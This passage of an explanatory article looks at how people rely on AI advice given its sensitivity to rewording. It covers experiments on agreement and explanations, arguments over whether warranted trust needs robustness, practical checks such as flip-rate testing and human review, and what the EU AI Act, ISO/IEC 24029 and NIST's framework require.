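| They agreed: people followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| They agreed: people rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| They disagreed: people followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
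| They disagreed: people rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the advice more often when they saw agreement, whether or not the advice was right, but seeing disagreement had almost no effect. Disagreement did lower reliance in the other experiments, perhaps because people had to work out the majority view themselves, while here they still had a single verdict to follow. Mishra and colleagues also point out that nobody told participants what a disagreement meant.

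Final decisions were right 61.8% of the time with the plain advice and 66.9% with separate judgements and written explanations. Both figures are below the 75% people would have scored by following every piece of advice. Most of the gain came from people following the AI more, and they became no better at spotting its mistakes.

Outside the experiment, agreement often carries some information, so trusting it is not always a mistake. But both judgements came from the same model and could share its errors. The same is true when a chatbot repeats its answer to a reworded question.

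### No direct test of robustness

These experiments varied what people saw, such as contradictions or the number of answers, but not the smoothness or local robustness of a network. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against systems in which a person makes the final decision, argues that users lose confidence faster as perturbations become stronger or more frequent, and that an attack then loses its influence because people stop following the model. This argument draws on earlier findings that people trust a system more when it is more accurate, but those findings don't measure how people respond to robustness.

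A direct test of whether robustness affects reliance would give two groups different models. The models would be equally accurate on the same cases but differ in how often a harmless change to the input flips their answers. If everyone asked each question once, both groups would see equally good advice and have no reason to behave differently. Robustness could affect reliance only if participants could reword their questions or if someone told them the flip rates.

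### Does warranted trust require robustness?

Whether people trust a system is a separate question from whether they should. On one view, they should trust it only if it is robust. Tocchetti and colleagues describe robustness as one of the core principles of trustworthy AI, an idea that the European Commission's expert group set out in its ethics guidelines.

The best argument for this view is that a patient can get the right advice partly through a lucky choice of words. For example, a model might correctly send a patient to hospital when it would have advised staying at home if the message had included "I think". A good average record is little comfort, because it can hide a high error rate among people who write in a certain way. If 95% of patients write plainly and get wrong advice 1% of the time, and 5% write anxiously and get it 15% of the time, the overall error rate is only 1.7%.

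The opposing view is that a good record on real cases is enough. People had good reason to take aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and current evidence as requirements for a claim of reliability. Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 randomly chosen messages from patients against their later diagnoses and finds 50 wrong recommendations. The true error rate is then probably between 0.4% and 0.7%. These messages contain typos, anxious phrasing and odd formatting as often as patients' messages normally do, so the count includes the errors these features cause.

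A low error rate also limits instability. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be right, so if typical wordings lead to errors 0.5% of the time, at most 1% of pairs of such wordings can get different answers. A strange input that produces a wrong answer does no harm if no patient would ever type it.

This second argument is convincing as long as conditions stay the same and nobody is trying to make the system fail. An attacker can search for inputs that are too rare to show up in the record. The record can also go out of date, so Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, the prompt or a connected tool changes. The problem of the anxious patients also remains, although a hospital can reduce it by measuring errors separately for different groups and writing styles.

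No useful classifier is stable at every input, so the demand for robustness has limits. A patient can reasonably ask that the advice not depend on medically irrelevant details. Pan and colleagues start from records and operating conditions, but they ask for something similar, that a system's repeated answers not contradict one another when they are presented as certain.

### What users and organizations can do

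The simplest check is to reword the question and ask again, preferably in a new conversation so that the first answer does not influence the second. This takes a minute or two but can easily miss a problem. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, asking twice produces both answers in only 32% of cases, and asking five times does so in 67%. People should decide beforehand that a repeated answer proves little, given how strongly agreement swayed the car buyers.

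Challenging the model in the same conversation seems to help less. When participants in the ChatGPT study by Kim and colleagues repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again", they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

Checking a source may be a better use of the time. In the larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, when Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened links spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. They chose to open them, so they may have been more careful in other ways. The links also mostly led to accurate pages. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

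An organization can test a system before using it, with the typos, phrasings and formats that its own users produce. Most of the work is checking that each variation leaves the right answer unchanged. For 500 cases with five variations each, an expert who needs one minute per variation will take about 42 hours. Running each original and each variation five times, to separate the effect of wording from chance, takes 15,000 answers. The test covers only the variations that someone thought to include.

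Developers could publish the results as flip rates, the share of cases in which a harmless change alters the answer. A flip rate is useful only with a description of the changes and the number of repeated runs, since a developer can get a low figure by choosing mild changes. It also needs an accuracy figure, because a system that gives everyone the same advice has a flip rate of zero. Small tests give imprecise results. If 25 of 500 cases flip, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 7%. Each new version of the model needs a new test.

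Another option is to send unstable cases to a person. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case over. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, and the advice changes with the wording for 80 of them. At ten minutes each, reviewing those 80 takes more than 13 hours of staff time a day, and the system also has to run every message at least twice. If the system makes 60 errors a day and only 25 are among the unstable cases, review can catch at most those 25, because the reviewer never sees the other 35.

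The reviewer may also follow the AI too readily. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate judgements only when they conflict, telling people what a conflict implies about reliability, and explaining why the judgements differ. This would avoid falsely reassuring people when the judgements agree, but the researchers have not yet tested it.

### What rules ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, developers must also protect them against adversarial examples. The high-risk category includes systems for emergency patient triage, but may not include a general chatbot that someone asks about a headache.

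The Act sets no minimum robust accuracy, certified distance or maximum flip rate. However, Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness that the developer has tested and users can expect. The developer could do this by reporting a flip rate and describing the test.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these duties to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The date that applies to a developer's product therefore depends on the version of the Act in force.

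ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part, from 2021, gives an overview of the available methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove robustness. The series helps engineers measure robustness but does not set a minimum level.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. In Pan and colleagues' summary, it has four functions: "govern" covers accountability and change control, "map" covers the context in which the system operates, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers reducing risks and making improvements. NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for designing evaluations and examining their results. The framework lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so it contains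 no numerical threshold either.

A single threshold would be hard to write. Tocchetti and colleagues found that the meaning of "robustness" varies between research fields. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value does not apply to a patient's message, and a 5% flip rate might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for emergency triage. Each developer therefore has to choose its own measure and limit, so buyers may be unable to compare two products that both meet the rules.
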